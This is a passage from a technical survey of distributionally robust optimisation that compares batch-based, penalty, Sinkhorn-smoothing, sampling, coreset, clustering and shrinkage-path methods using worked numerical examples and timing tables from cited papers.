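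One way to test a batch size is to hold x fixed and compare the average batch value at n, 2n and 4n, which requires only losses. If the average keeps rising, the surrogate is well below the robust risk at that x. The surrogate may still have nearly the right minimiser, as in the experiments of Levy and colleagues. A better test is therefore to train once with n points per batch and once with 4n, then compute the robust risk of both decisions on the full data. If the decision from the smaller batch is clearly worse, n is too small. The average batch value cannot replace the full-data robust risk in this comparison, because it is lowest where the bias is greatest.

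Bias and noise are easy to confuse because both can keep the full-data robust risk above its minimum. Reducing the step size lowers the risk if the cause is noise, but not if it is bias. With bias, repeated runs with different random draws also end at about the same value, and only a larger batch or a method without batch bias will lower it.

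## Penalties and smoothing when the adversary moves the data

With a transport set, the adversary has to search for the most damaging location z around every data point. Training on small batches reduces the number of searches but doesn't make each one easier, and a single search can be intractable for a neural network.

Trainers can avoid the hard search by penalizing moving the data so heavily that the search becomes easy, by replacing the search with a penalty on how steep the loss is, or by replacing the maximum with a kind of average over random locations.

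### Fixing the multiplier

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, give up the choice of radius. They fix the multiplier λ in advance and minimise

(1/N) Σᵢ φᵢ(x), where φᵢ(x) = max over z of [ ℓ(x, z) − (λ/2)‖z − zᵢ‖² ]

Half the squared distance now replaces the distance as the measure of each move, so short moves count for less and long moves for more. The radius ρ therefore limits half the average squared distance moved. In classification, the adversary usually moves only the inputs, not the labels.

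Each update works as follows:

1. Draw a random data point zᵢ and start the search at z = zᵢ.
2. Move z uphill on the loss minus the penalty, for about 15 steps.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x at the final z, and move x a short distance in the opposite direction.

The best z depends on x, but this dependence can be left out of step 3. At a smooth maximum, a small change in z hardly changes the value being maximized, so only the direct effect of x matters.

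The search is easy when λ is large. Suppose the curvature of the loss in z never exceeds L. The penalty curves downwards by λ in every direction, so if λ is greater than L, the loss minus the penalty also curves downwards everywhere. It then has a single peak, which a climb from any starting point will reach. With a step size of 1/λ, each step of the climb is

z ← zᵢ + ∇ℓ(x, z)/λ

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to z. Every step multiplies the distance to the peak by at most L/λ. With λ = 2L, 15 steps shrink the distance by a factor of more than 32,000. With λ = 1.1L, about a quarter of it may remain.

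For smooth losses that are not convex in x, Sinha and colleagues prove that the method approaches a near-stationary point at the same rate as ordinary training, needing on the order of 1/ε⁴ updates. Error in the search adds a fixed amount to the final error. More updates do not remove this amount, and it grows as λ approaches L. Their implementation took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training.

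### Why a large λ covers only small shifts

At the peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, so the point has moved by ∇ℓ(x, z)/λ. If the slope of the loss never exceeds G, no point moves farther than G/λ. The search is guaranteed to be easy only when λ is greater than L, and in that case every point moves less than G/L.

For a loss shaped like a sine wave, G/L is about 16% of a wavelength. An adversary with a larger budget might reach the next crest, and an uphill search from the data point could stop at the wrong crest. A deep network's loss can rise and fall many times over a short distance, so the guarantee may cover only very small movements.

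Many networks have no finite L because they use rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output zero for negative inputs and have a kink at zero. Sinha and colleagues prove that finding the worst perturbation is NP-hard for such networks, and recommend smooth units instead. They trained a tiny network to separate points inside a circle from points outside it. With smooth units the learned boundary was symmetric, like the data, but with ReLUs it was lopsided.

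Smooth units do not guarantee that λ is large enough to give the penalised loss the downward curvature the method requires. In a test on handwritten digits, the loss had that curvature at 98% of the training points. The method matched or outperformed other forms of adversarial training when the perturbations were too small for a person to notice, but did worse when they were large. Sinha and colleagues say that when λ is small, the method is a heuristic, as its competitors are.

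### The radius becomes a result

When λ is fixed, the user learns the radius only after training. This radius, ρ̂, is the average transport cost of the adversary's moves. At ρ̂, λρ̂ plus the average of the φᵢ equals the robust risk of x. At any other radius ρ, λρ plus the same average is still an upper bound on the robust risk, so one run gives a certificate for every radius.

The data points are again 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and the loss equals the data value. At λ = 1, every point moves up by 1 at a transport cost of 0.5. This raises the average loss to 5, so the average φᵢ is 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and ρ̂ is 0.5. At ρ = 0.5, the certificate and the robust risk are both 5. At ρ = 2, the certificate is 6.5, while the robust risk is 6.

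As with any transport dual, these bounds hold only if every search finds the true peak. (They also concern only the sample. For the true distribution, Sinha and colleagues add a term for sampling error.)

A user who needs protection at a particular radius must retrain with different values of λ until ρ̂ matches that radius. The same λ can give very different radii for two models, because points move farther where the loss is steeper.

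### Replacing the search with a penalty

Sometimes the search has a closed-form answer. Kuhn and colleagues note that training with many popular regularisers, penalties that discourage extreme models, is equivalent to solving a robust problem. In an earlier example, the convex loss depended on the data only through z·x, and robustness added a multiple of ‖x‖ to the average loss.

Linear regression with squared errors also has an exact formula. The model predicts a number b from measurements a as a·x, and the adversary may move a but not b, at a cost of half the squared distance. Wang, Gao and Xie (2021), in *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the robust risk as a minimum over λ. Carrying out that minimisation leaves

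robust risk = (√R + r‖x‖)²

where R is the mean squared error on the data and r = √(2ρ) is the root-mean-square distance the adversary may move the points. Robust training then takes about as long as ordinary regression with a penalty on the size of x.

Such formulas exist only for a limited class of convex losses and costs, as Sinha and colleagues point out, and they generally need data that can lie anywhere. For other smooth losses, a similar penalty is accurate when the radius is small. If data point i moves by a short distance δᵢ, its loss rises by about ∇ℓᵢ·δᵢ. The adversary gets the most from the budget by moving every point along its own gradient, in proportion to its steepness. This gives

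robust risk ≈ (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ + r √( (1/N) Σᵢ ‖∇ℓᵢ‖² )

If the curvature of the loss never exceeds L and the data are unrestricted, the approximation is off by at most Lr²/2 in either direction. A user who knows L can therefore add Lr²/2 to the approximation to get a certificate.

In the regression example, the approximation deteriorates quickly as r grows. With R = 9 and ‖x‖ = 2, the robust risk is (3 + 2r)² and the approximation is 9 + 12r. At r = 0.1, the robust risk is 10.24 and the approximation is 10.2. At r = 1 they are 25 and 21, and at r = 3 they are 81 and 45.

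The gradient penalty needs no inner maximization, but it does need the gradient of the loss with respect to the data. Training then differentiates that gradient with respect to x, which usually takes a few times as long as computing one ordinary gradient. Small batches bias the penalty downwards, because the square root of a batch average is, on average, lower than the square root of the true average. Fixing λ removes the square root, since φᵢ is approximately ℓᵢ + ‖∇ℓᵢ‖²/(2λ) when λ is large.

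A more serious weakness is that the penalty depends only on the slope at the data points. Suppose the loss is max(0, z − 1) and every data point is at 0. The loss and its gradient are both zero there, so the approximation is zero for every r. But with r = 1, the adversary can move a quarter of the data to z = 2, which gives a robust risk of 0.25. A flexible model can make this worse during training by flattening the loss at the data points while leaving it steep nearby.

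### When robustness leaves the decision unchanged

An exact formula can also show that a robust problem isn't worth solving. Let the loss be |x − z|, let the data lie anywhere, and let movement cost the ordinary distance. Moving a point directly away from x by one unit raises the loss by one, and no move does better. The robust risk is therefore

(1/N) Σᵢ |x − zᵢ| + ρ

for every x. Robustness adds the same amount to every decision, so the best decision doesn't change. With the data 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10 and ρ = 0.5, the robust risk is 2.7 at x = 3 and 2.9 at x = 4, compared with average losses of 2.2 and 2.4. Both problems select the median, 3, at any radius.

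Wang and colleagues encountered this case in a newsvendor problem with one product, bought for 5 and sold for 7. They left the Wasserstein model with ordinary distance out of their comparison because it produced the same decisions as ordinary training.

Squared distance does change the decision in this problem. A fall in demand lowers revenue by 7 per unit if demand is below the order x, but has no effect if demand is well above x. For small r, the gradient penalty is therefore 7r times the square root of the share of data points below x. This share grows with x, so the robust seller orders less.

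### Smoothing the maximum

The methods so far need a smooth loss or a convenient formula. Another approach keeps a general loss but replaces the maximum over z with a log-sum-exp, a smooth function that gives most of its weight to the highest values:

φᵢ(x) ≈ τ log E[ exp( (ℓ(x, z) − λc(z, zᵢ)) / τ ) ]

Here c(z, zᵢ) is the cost of moving zᵢ to z, and the expectation is over locations z drawn from a reference distribution, such as random noise around zᵢ. When the smoothing strength τ is very large, the result is close to the plain average over the reference distribution. As τ falls to zero, it approaches the maximum over the support of that distribution.

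Suppose the loss after the movement cost is 1 in a region with reference probability 0.01 and 0 everywhere else. The true maximum is 1, and the smoothed one is

τ log( 0.99 + 0.01 exp(1/τ) )

This is about 0.017 at τ = 1, 0.54 at τ = 0.1 and 0.95 at τ = 0.01. The smoothed value never exceeds the maximum, so at the same λ and ρ the smoothed objective is never above the Wasserstein dual and is usually below it. It is therefore a surrogate for the Wasserstein robust risk and not a certificate.

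Wang and colleagues show that a version of this objective is the exact robust risk for a different ambiguity set. They measure the distance between distributions with the Sinkhorn distance, which is the usual transport cost plus γ times a relative entropy. The entropy term discourages the adversary from sending all of a data point's weight to a single location. When a move costs half the squared distance, their dual is

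min over λ of [ λρ̄ + (1/N) Σᵢ λγ log E exp( ℓ(x, z)/(λγ) ) ]

with z drawn from Gaussian noise of variance γ around zᵢ. The smoothing strength τ is therefore λγ. The movement cost no longer appears because the Gaussian distribution already accounts for it, and ρ̄ is the radius after the same adjustment.

In effect, this replaces each data point with noisy copies and lets the adversary reweight the copies of each point, with an average KL divergence of at most ρ̄/γ. The computation resembles that for a KL set, but the adversary can now put weight where there are no data. At ρ̄ = 0, the adversary has no budget left for reweighting, so the problem is ordinary training on the noisy copies.

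The worst-case distribution also differs. In a Wasserstein ball around N data points, it sits on at most N + 1 locations, while in the Sinkhorn version it spreads over the whole space, which Wang and colleagues consider more plausible when the true data are continuous. Someone who prefers the Sinkhorn set for that reason is solving the intended problem exactly, up to solver tolerance, but for someone who wanted a Wasserstein ball it is a surrogate. The same radius value can't be reused, because ρ̄ = 0.5 and ρ = 0.5 allow different distributions. In the regression example, the Sinkhorn risk is higher than the Wasserstein risk when the two radii are numerically equal.

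For some losses, the Sinkhorn problem also has a closed form. If the loss is z·x, the closed form is the average loss plus √(2ρ̄)‖x‖, so no sampling is needed.

### The sampled gradient

For most losses, the expectation inside the logarithm has no formula, and the trainer has to estimate it from samples. Write w(z) for exp((ℓ(x, z) − λc(z, zᵢ))/τ). The smoothed maximum is τ log E[w(z)]. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to x is τ times the gradient of E[w(z)], divided by E[w(z)]. The gradient of w(z) is itself w(z)∇ₓℓ(x, z)/τ, so the factors of τ cancel, leaving

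E[ w(z) ∇ₓℓ(x, z) ] / E[ w(z) ]

This is a weighted average of ordinary gradients, with more weight on locations where the loss is high. With S samples z₁, …, z_S around a data point, the estimate is

Σₛ w(zₛ) ∇ₓℓ(x, zₛ) / Σₛ w(zₛ)

For a finite S, this estimate is biased because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. Villuendas, Besançon and Malick (2026), in *First-Order Methods for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Constrained Optimization*, prove that the bias vanishes as S grows. KL sets cause the same bias on small batches, but here the trainer generates the samples from noise, so the size of the dataset does not limit S.

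Wang and colleagues analyse losses that are convex in x and have bounded values and slopes. Training with the estimate above needs on the order of 1/ε³ samples in total, because each update needs about 1/ε samples to keep the bias low. The multilevel Monte Carlo method from the previous section reduces the total to 1/ε², up to logarithms, the same order as ordinary training. Neither total depends on N. At ε = 0.01, ignoring constants, the reduction is from a million samples to 10,000.

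These figures are for a fixed λ. To find the best λ for a given radius, Wang and colleagues repeatedly narrow an interval for λ, retraining each time, which adds a factor of order log(1/ε). They don't update λ together with x because, as with the chi-square ball, small values of λ make the gradients noisy.

The multilevel estimator clearly outperformed the plain one in tests on regression and portfolio problems, although a similar estimator had never reached the target in Levy and colleagues' experiments on reweighting sets. The regression tests used λ = 1,000 and γ = 0.1, so τ = 100. A τ this large tends to keep the weights even and the noise low, which may explain part of the difference.

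### Small τ needs more samples

The rate of 1/ε² leaves out a constant that depends heavily on τ. For losses between 0 and B, Wang and colleagues bound the bias of the smoothed value by

τ exp(2B/τ) / (2S)

With B = 1 and τ = 0.1, this bound is 24 million divided by S, so guaranteeing a bias of at most 0.01 requires 2.4 billion samples per data point. At τ = 0.01, the same guarantee requires more than 10^86 samples per data point.

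The bound is very pessimistic for the example above, but the problem still occurs. The next table gives the trainer's average estimate of the smoothed maximum from S samples, again with a loss of 1 in a region with probability 0.01.

| τ | Exact smoothed maximum | S = 10 | S = 100 | S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.017 | 0.016 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.09 | 0.61 | 0.95 |

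At τ = 1, ten samples are enough, but the smoothed maximum is so close to the plain average of 0.01 that it offers almost no protection. At τ = 0.01, the smoothed maximum is close to the true one, but ten samples miss the dangerous region about 90% of the time, and the gradient then carries no information about it. When a single sample lands there, it gets nearly all the weight, so the estimate is about as noisy as one from a single sample.

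A thousand samples are enough here because the region isn't very rare. If its probability were 10⁻²⁰, the smoothed maximum at τ = 0.01 would still be 0.54, but drawing enough samples to hit the region would be infeasible. Training would proceed as if the region didn't exist, and nothing in the output would reveal the error.

If one sample regularly takes most of the total weight, that is a sign that the trainer needs more samples or a larger τ. Evenly spread weights are only weak evidence that the sampling is adequate, since the weights also look even when every sample has missed the region.

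A moderate amount of smoothing may be best. When Wang and colleagues increased γ in the newsvendor and portfolio problems, performance on new data generally improved at first and then worsened. Smoothing therefore adds a second parameter to tune, γ, which they choose by cross-validation.

### Sampling in high dimensions

Random noise is less likely to hit harmful locations as the number of dimensions grows. Suppose the loss has a constant slope G, and the trainer adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each of the m coordinates. The noise moves the point by about σ√m, but nearly all of this movement is perpendicular to the gradient and doesn't change the loss. The best of 1,000 samples raises the loss by about 3.2Gσ on average. Moving the same distance straight up the gradient raises it by Gσ√m, which is 100Gσ when m = 10,000. Even with a million samples, the best one raises the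 loss by only about 4.9Gσ on average.

The noise also uses up the adversary's budget. When movement is measured by squared distance, the convergence proof of Villuendas and colleagues requires the radius ρ to be greater than σ²m, the average squared distance that the noise alone moves a point. As ρ approaches σ²m, their bound on the best λ goes to infinity. With ρ = 1 and m = 122,500, σ has to be below 0.003, so the samples cover only a tiny neighbourhood of each data point.

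That value of m comes from one of their own examples, a network design problem in which each pair of 350 possible links has an uncertain cost. With 100 data points and only ten samples for each, one update would have to generate about 122 million random numbers, or roughly 1 GB. They avoid this by drawing a small batch of data points for each update. (Their paper combines this gradient with the Frank–Wolfe method, which suits decisions with complicated constraints, such as traffic routes.)

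### Climbing with noise

The gradient with respect to z can guide the samples towards high losses. Wang (2025), in *Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, does this with Langevin dynamics, a random walk that tends to move uphill. With a step size h, each step is

z ← z + h[ ∇ℓ(x, z)/λ − (z − zᵢ) ] + √(2hγ) × Gaussian noise

After enough small steps, z is approximately a random draw from the worst-case distribution around zᵢ. The trainer can then compute the gradient of the loss with respect to x at z without having to weight the samples. The samples are also useful on their own, for instance as stress-test scenarios.

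At γ = 0 the noise disappears, and the walk becomes the gradient ascent that Sinha and colleagues use for a fixed λ. With noise, z can leave a local maximum and reach a higher one, so λ no longer has to exceed L.

Wang proves that the method finds a near-stationary point in on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations if it runs a long walk before every update of x. A second version keeps the samples from one update to the next and moves each by a single step when its turn comes. This lowers the number of updates to the order of 1/ε⁴, but the proof assumes infinitely many samples around each data point. In the paper's experiments, the method still converged with finitely many samples.

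Both results assume that the gradient of the loss changes smoothly with z. They also assume a log-Sobolev inequality, which ensures that the walk spreads over the whole worst-case distribution reasonably quickly. A small τ can make the walk very slow. If two peaks are separated by a dip of depth H, the time to cross from one to the other grows roughly like exp(H/τ). For H = 1, this factor is about 22,000 at τ = 0.1 and has 44 digits at τ = 0.01. The walk handles many dimensions better than blind sampling does, but greater accuracy can still require much more computation.

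The best rates for the sampled dual gradient rely on bounded losses, which rules out squared errors on unrestricted data. *Nested Stochastic Gradient Descent for Sinkhorn Distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Yang, Zhou and Lu, 2025) drops this assumption and also allows nonconvex losses. In its dual form, each data point has its own extra variable, which the method estimates by stochastic steps within each update. The number of samples the method needs grows polynomially with 1/ε and doesn't depend on the number of data points or parameters.

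### Measured running times

Wang and colleagues timed several of these methods on a laptop. The table gives average seconds per problem, with movement measured by squared distance. The image problems train a linear classifier on features from an existing neural network.

| Problem | Ordinary training | Wasserstein | Wasserstein method | Sinkhorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newsvendor, 100 data points | 0.018 | 1.31 | Linear program on a grid of 200 locations | 0.11 |
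| Portfolio, 400 data points, 30 assets | 0.045 | 0.056 | Exact convex program | 0.14 |
| Portfolio, 100 data points, 100 assets | 0.023 | 0.059 | Exact convex program | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-10, 50,000 images | 10.6 | 53.0 | Fixed λ, 15-step climb | 47.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet, 90,000 images | 45.5 | 347 | Fixed λ, 15-step climb | 198 |

On the portfolios, the exact Wasserstein program was 2.5 to 8 times faster than smoothing with the Sinkhorn method. On the newsvendor problem, smoothing was about 12 times faster than the alternative, a grid. That grid covered a single product, and covering two products at the same spacing would need 40,000 locations.

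On the images, the two approximations took between four and eight times as long as ordinary training, and the Sinkhorn method was the faster of the two on both data sets. The Sinkhorn method has two parameters to tune, but Wang and colleagues tried only nine combinations of them, compared with twelve values of λ for the Wasserstein method. The climb was only a heuristic in these tests, because λ was not always large enough to guarantee a single peak.

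## Making the problem smaller or solving it fewer times

The last two sections described ways to reduce the computation in each training step, by using small batches or simplifying the adversary's search. A user can also keep the robust formulation and reduce the number of data points, dimensions or solves. This helps most with transport sets, because their exact programs often need a separate copy of many variables for each data point, and cross-validation can require solving the whole program 150 times.

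### A weighted subset of the data

The simplest way to shrink a data set is to draw a random sample, but a small sample may miss rare points with very high losses. A coreset is a weighted subset that gives nearly the same answer as the full data. *Coresets for Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) requires the robust risk around the weighted subset to be within a factor of 1 ± ε of that around all N points, for every decision x.

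It is hard to choose a subset that preserves the robust risk directly, because the worst distribution changes with x. The dual form avoids this problem because, for a fixed multiplier λ, it depends on the data only through the average of φᵢ, the result of the adversary's search at data point i. If the subset reproduces this average to within a factor of 1 ± ε for every x and every relevant λ, it also reproduces the robust risk to within that factor. The relevant range of λ is bounded, because the term λρ alone exceeds the robust risk when λ is very large.

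The method builds the subset as follows:

1. Pick one decision and one value of λ, and compute a lower and an upper bound on φᵢ for every data point.
2. Group the points by their lower bounds: those up to the average, those between one and two times the average, those between two and four times, and so on. Do the same with the upper bounds.
3. Treat each combination of a lower group and an upper group as a cell, and draw the same number of points at random from every cell that isn't empty.
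4. Weight each drawn point by the number of points it stands for.

A million data points fall into at most 441 cells. Rare points with high values get cells of their own, so the sample can't miss them.

The best decision on the coreset has a full-data robust risk at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the minimum, which is about 22% above the minimum at ε = 0.1. Dividing the coreset's robust risk by 1 − ε gives an upper bound on the full-data robust risk. Both bounds hold with probability at least 1 − 1/N over the random draws.

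Ignoring logarithms, each cell needs on the order of S²d/ε² points. The factor S is at least 1, and it grows when the bounds in step 1 are loose, when the loss varies a lot across the allowed decisions, or when the adversary moves points far. Since the required number of points doesn't otherwise depend on N, the guarantee becomes more useful as the data set grows, but the data set must be very large. Even with S = 1 and ignoring constants, a linear classifier on the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit needs 78,400 points per cell for ε = 0.1, while the MNIST training set has about 12,000 images for each pair of digits.

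Much smaller coresets can still work in practice. Huang and colleagues trained robust logistic regression on a letter-recognition data set and averaged the results over 50 trials. Training on a coreset with 1% of the data gave a robust risk 16% higher than training on all of it, compared with 22% higher for a uniform random sample of the same size. With 10% of the data, the increases were 1.4% and 1.6%. On pairs of handwritten digits, 0.5% of the data was too little for either method. Accuracy in distinguishing 4 from 9 fell from 94% to 62% with the coreset and 59% with the uniform sample.

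Both methods use the same number of points in these comparisons, but the coreset runs took about twice as long or more. In one test with deliberately corrupted training data, a 1% coreset took 10.3% of the full training time and reached 84% test accuracy, while a 5% uniform sample took 10.5% of the time and reached 91%. For support vector machines on the letter data, the coreset runs took between 45% and 98% of the full time. In these tests, a larger random sample was a better use of the time.

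Reusing the coreset could change that. The upper limit on λ falls as the radius grows, so a coreset built for one radius is also valid for every larger one. A user can therefore build one coreset for the smallest radius on the cross-validation grid and reuse it for the others.

Sampling also works when a problem has too many possible scenarios to list. *Approximation Algorithms for Distributionally Robust Stochastic Optimization with Black-Box Distributions* (Linhares and Swamy, 2019) studies two-stage problems, such as opening warehouses before demand is known and adding more afterwards at a higher price. Linhares and Swamy prove that the number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the input, the price increase and 1/ε. But the guarantee for the final decision is much looser than a coreset's. For one version of the warehouse problem, the decision's cost is guaranteed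 to be at most about 22 times the optimum.

### Replacing clusters with their averages

*Mean Robust Optimization* (Wang, Becker and colleagues, 2022) groups similar data points into C clusters and replaces each cluster with its average, weighted by the number of points in it. The ambiguity set is then a Wasserstein ball around C points instead of N. Setting C = N gives the original problem, while setting C = 1 with a concave loss gives a classical robust problem in which the adversary may move the overall average by at most ρ.

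The guarantee still holds if the radius increases by η, the average distance from a data point to its cluster's centre. Any distribution within ρ of the data is within ρ + η of the centres, so the robust risk around the centres at radius ρ + η is an upper bound on the original robust risk at radius ρ.

In the earlier example, the data are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the loss is |x − z|, the radius is 0.5, and there are no limits on where the data can lie. The best decision is x = 3, with a robust risk of 2.7. Clustering the first four points at their centre, 2.5, and leaving 10 on its own changes the best decision to x = 2.5, with an apparent robust risk of 2.0. The robust risk of that decision on the original data is 2.8, so clustering did little harm to the decision but made the reported risk far too low. The average distance η from the points to their cluster centres is 0.8. Adding η to the radius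 gives 1.3, and at that radius the clustered problem gives a risk of 2.8, which is a valid certificate.

Enlarging the radius can also be unnecessary. The effect of clustering at an unchanged radius depends on the shape of the loss:

- If the loss is affine in the data and the data can lie anywhere, clustering changes nothing, and a single cluster gives the exact solution.
- If the loss is concave, clustering can only raise the robust risk. The increase is at most LD/2, where L is the largest curvature of the loss and D is the average squared distance to the cluster centres.
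- If the loss is a maximum of several concave pieces, clustering can also lower the robust risk, by at most an amount δ.

If limits on the data restrict the adversary, the possible increase also includes the effect of those limits. For affine pieces and unrestricted data, δ is at most η times the steepest slope. In the example, the slope is 1 and the risk at x = 2.5 fell by exactly 0.8, so this bound can be tight. After solving the small problem, the user can calculate δ in one pass through the data and add it to the reported risk to get a certificate.

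To choose the number of clusters, C, Wang and colleagues plot D against C and look for the point where the curve flattens, which doesn't require solving the robust problem. They repeated each of their experiments 50 times. Once they had tuned the radius for each C, a few clusters gave nearly the same trade-off between objective value and reliability as the full data. The table shows four of these experiments.

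| Problem | Data points | Clusters | Approximate speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing investment projects | 120 | 2 | 100 times |
| Portfolio of at most 5 out of 50 stocks | 1,000 | 5 | 10 to 1,000 times |
| Locating facilities | 50 | 5 | 10 times |
| Newsvendor with two products | 100 | 5 | 10 times |

Clustering reduced the program in the first problem from 26,626 variables to 666. Of the four problems, all except the newsvendor include yes-or-no decisions, which make large programs especially slow to solve.

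Some of these tests used data that suited clustering. The investment and facility data were each drawn from two distributions, and in both cases the curve flattened at two clusters. The stock and newsvendor data had no built-in groups, so their results are better evidence of how well clustering works. All the tests used test data from the same distribution as the training data, so they don't show how well clustering preserves protection against distribution shift.

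Clustering gets harder as the number of dimensions m grows, because halving η takes about 2^m times as many clusters if the points are spread evenly. Averaging can also hide a rare but real danger. In the newsvendor test, Wang and colleagues added a day with no demand for either product and found that merging it with other points protected the solution against an outlier. This is an advantage if the day was a recording error, but if it was the start of a recession, the clustered problem understates the risk.

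### Fewer dimensions

For many robust problems, the dimension m matters more than N. A 2022 paper by Cheramin and co-authors, cited by Meng and colleagues, approximates problems with Wasserstein sets, and with sets defined by means and variances, in two ways. It either splits the uncertain quantities into blocks or keeps only their principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. It also bounds the gap between the approximate and exact values, so a user can trade accuracy for time. Simple versions of both methods for a Wasserstein ball show where the error comes from.

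The principal-components method projects every data point onto the chosen directions and lets the adversary move points only along them. Now η is the average distance the projection moves a point, and G is the steepest slope of the loss in the directions left out. If the data can lie anywhere, the robust risk computed from the reduced problem is at most Gη above that of the full problem and at most G(η + ρ) below it.

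The first quantity, η, is small when the data vary little in the dropped directions. If those directions hold 1% of the total variance, η is at most 10% of the data's root-mean-square distance from their mean. But the term Gρ remains even if η is zero, because the adversary in the original problem can use its whole budget in a direction that the reduced problem leaves out. For example, if a portfolio holds a currency whose exchange rate has hardly moved for years, principal component analysis will drop the exchange rate, and the reduced problem will offer no protection against a devaluation. It is therefore safer to choose the directions by how steep the loss is in them as well as by how much the data vary.

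Splitting the problem into blocks works well when the loss is a sum of separate terms. In the 20-item newsvendor problem, four blocks of five items need only 4 × 2⁵ = 128 pieces per data point, instead of about a million. If each block has its own adversary with the full radius ρ, the total is a safe upper bound, as it was for the separate generators in the power grid problem. If the adversaries divide the radius between them, the total is a lower bound.

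The upper bound can be quite loose. If demand can take any value and every item has the same steepest slope, using four blocks doubles the amount that robustness adds to the average loss. Using twenty blocks of one item each requires only 40 pieces but multiplies that amount by about 4.5.

### Searching a line between two solutions

The shrinkage path heuristic of Meng and colleagues avoids nearly all the robust solves that cross-validation normally needs. It starts from two decisions. One is the ordinary solution x(0), which minimises the average loss. The other is the fully worst-case solution x(∞), which minimises the largest loss that any possible data point could cause. The heuristic then considers only the decisions on the line between them,

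x = (1 − t) x(0) + t x(∞), with t between 0 and 1

For example, let the loss be |x − z|, where x is the order and z is demand. Let the data be 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, and suppose demand must lie between 0 and 10. The ordinary solution is the median, 3. The worst-case solution is 5, the only order that keeps the loss at or below 5 for every possible demand. The heuristic therefore tries orders between 3 and 5.

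If the radius is known, the user computes the robust risk at, say, 30 points on the line and keeps the one with the lowest risk. Each evaluation still needs the adversary's search at every data point, so the saving in computation is usually modest. The saving is much larger when the radius is unknown, because cross-validation can choose t directly by comparing average losses on the held-out data, without an adversary. The worst-case solution doesn't depend on the sample, so it only needs to be computed once for all the folds. Five-fold cross-validation then needs one worst-case solve and six ordinary ones, compared with 151 robust solves for a grid of 30 positive radii.

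This procedure never sets a radius, so it gives no robust risk value for its output. A user who wants one has to pick a radius afterwards and evaluate the final decision at that radius. When the loss is convex in the data, the worst-case solution can be as hard to find as the adversary's best move, although cutting-plane methods often find it in practice.

### How far the line can be from the optimum

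With one product, the line covers every order between the two solutions. With several, a single t moves all the orders by the same fraction of the way, while the exact solution can move some much sooner than others. Meng and colleagues bound the resulting error for losses of the form L(z·x), where L is convex. If no two possible data points are more than D apart, the robust risk of the best decision on the line exceeds the minimum by at most

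ρ (1 − ρ/D) Lip(L) ‖x(0)‖

for radii up to D, where Lip(L) is the steepest slope of L. The bound is zero at ρ = 0 and ρ = D, and some problems attain it.

This guarantee is weak at the small radii people normally use. The ordinary solution, used unchanged, has a robust risk at most ρ Lip(L) ‖x(0)‖ above the minimum, because the adversary can't raise that solution's loss by more than this amount. At a radius of 5% of D, the line improves this bound by only 5%.

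The error bound is tighter for a quadratic loss with unrestricted data, where it depends on the condition number κ, the ratio of the data's largest to smallest average squared size across directions. The error is at most 1.3% of the largest average squared size times ‖x(0)‖² at κ = 2, 6.4% at κ = 10, and about 9% for any κ. Searching the line also has a smaller worst-case error than picking the better of its two ends. The ratio of the first worst-case error to the second is at most 0.21 at κ = 2 and 0.84 at κ = 10. These cases are mainly of theoretical interest, because the robust problem reduces to ordinary training with a penalty, which is easy to solve exactly.

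For harder problems, the user can calculate bounds after the fact. The robust risk of the chosen decision is an upper bound on the optimal value. For a lower bound, Meng and colleagues draw a second line, this time between distributions. One end is the empirical distribution P̂. The other is Q(∞), a distribution under which even the best decision does as badly as possible. The method goes as far towards Q(∞) as the radius allows, which gives the mixture

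(1 − ρ/W) P̂ + (ρ/W) Q(∞)

where W is the Wasserstein distance between the two and ρ is at most W. It then solves an ordinary training problem on this mixture. Since the mixture belongs to the ambiguity set, the lowest expected loss under it can't exceed the optimal robust risk.

In the example, Q(∞) puts half its weight on 0 and half on 10, so every allowed order has an expected loss of 5. The distance W is 2.8. At ρ = 0.5, Q(∞) has a weight of 0.5/2.8, or about 18%, in the mixture. The best order is still 3, with an expected loss of 0.82 × 2.2 + 0.18 × 5, or 2.7 with unrounded weights. The robust risk of ordering 3 is also 2.7, so the two bounds are equal, which proves that 3 is optimal.

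The two bounds are equal when ρ = 0 and when ρ ≥ W. Between these values, the gap shows how much the heuristic could be losing, but only if the adversary's search used to compute the upper bound finds the true maximum.

### Two experiments with very small samples

Meng and colleagues tested the heuristic on an inventory problem and a scheduling problem, each with 8 to 20 uncertain quantities and 100 random repetitions. They compared it with ordinary training, ordinary training with two common penalties, the better of the two ends of the line, Wasserstein training and the Sinkhorn method. All the tuned methods used five-fold cross-validation.

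| | Newsvendor | Appointment scheduling |
|---|---|---|
| Training samples | 15 | 10 |
| Test distribution | 80% training distribution, 20% uniform demand | Same as training |
| Wasserstein baseline | Exact program, or cutting planes for 20 items | Cutting planes with an approximate adversary |
| Share of the Wasserstein benefit kept | 85–110% | 45–70% |
| Speed-up over Wasserstein training | About 1,000 times | 1,000 to 10,000 times |

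Benefit here means the reduction in median excess cost on test data, relative to ordinary training. In the newsvendor problem, Wasserstein training was slightly better than the heuristic for up to 15 items and worse for 20. In the scheduling problem, the heuristic did better than ordinary training at every size but always worse than the Wasserstein and Sinkhorn methods. Penalties that pull the decision towards zero gave no benefit in either problem, so the direction of the line matters.

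That direction suited the newsvendor test unusually well. The shifted test data include new demand spread evenly between zero and each item's maximum. The best order for this demand is a fixed share of the maximum, up to the capacity limit, which is exactly what the worst-case solution orders. The line from the ordinary solution therefore ran directly towards the best decision for the new demand. A different shift might have needed a different direction. The scheduling test had no such coincidence, although it also differed in other ways.

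The worst-case solution also depends heavily on the range of data the user considers possible. In the earlier example, raising the maximum demand from 10 to 100 would move the far end of the line from 5 to 50 with the same sample.

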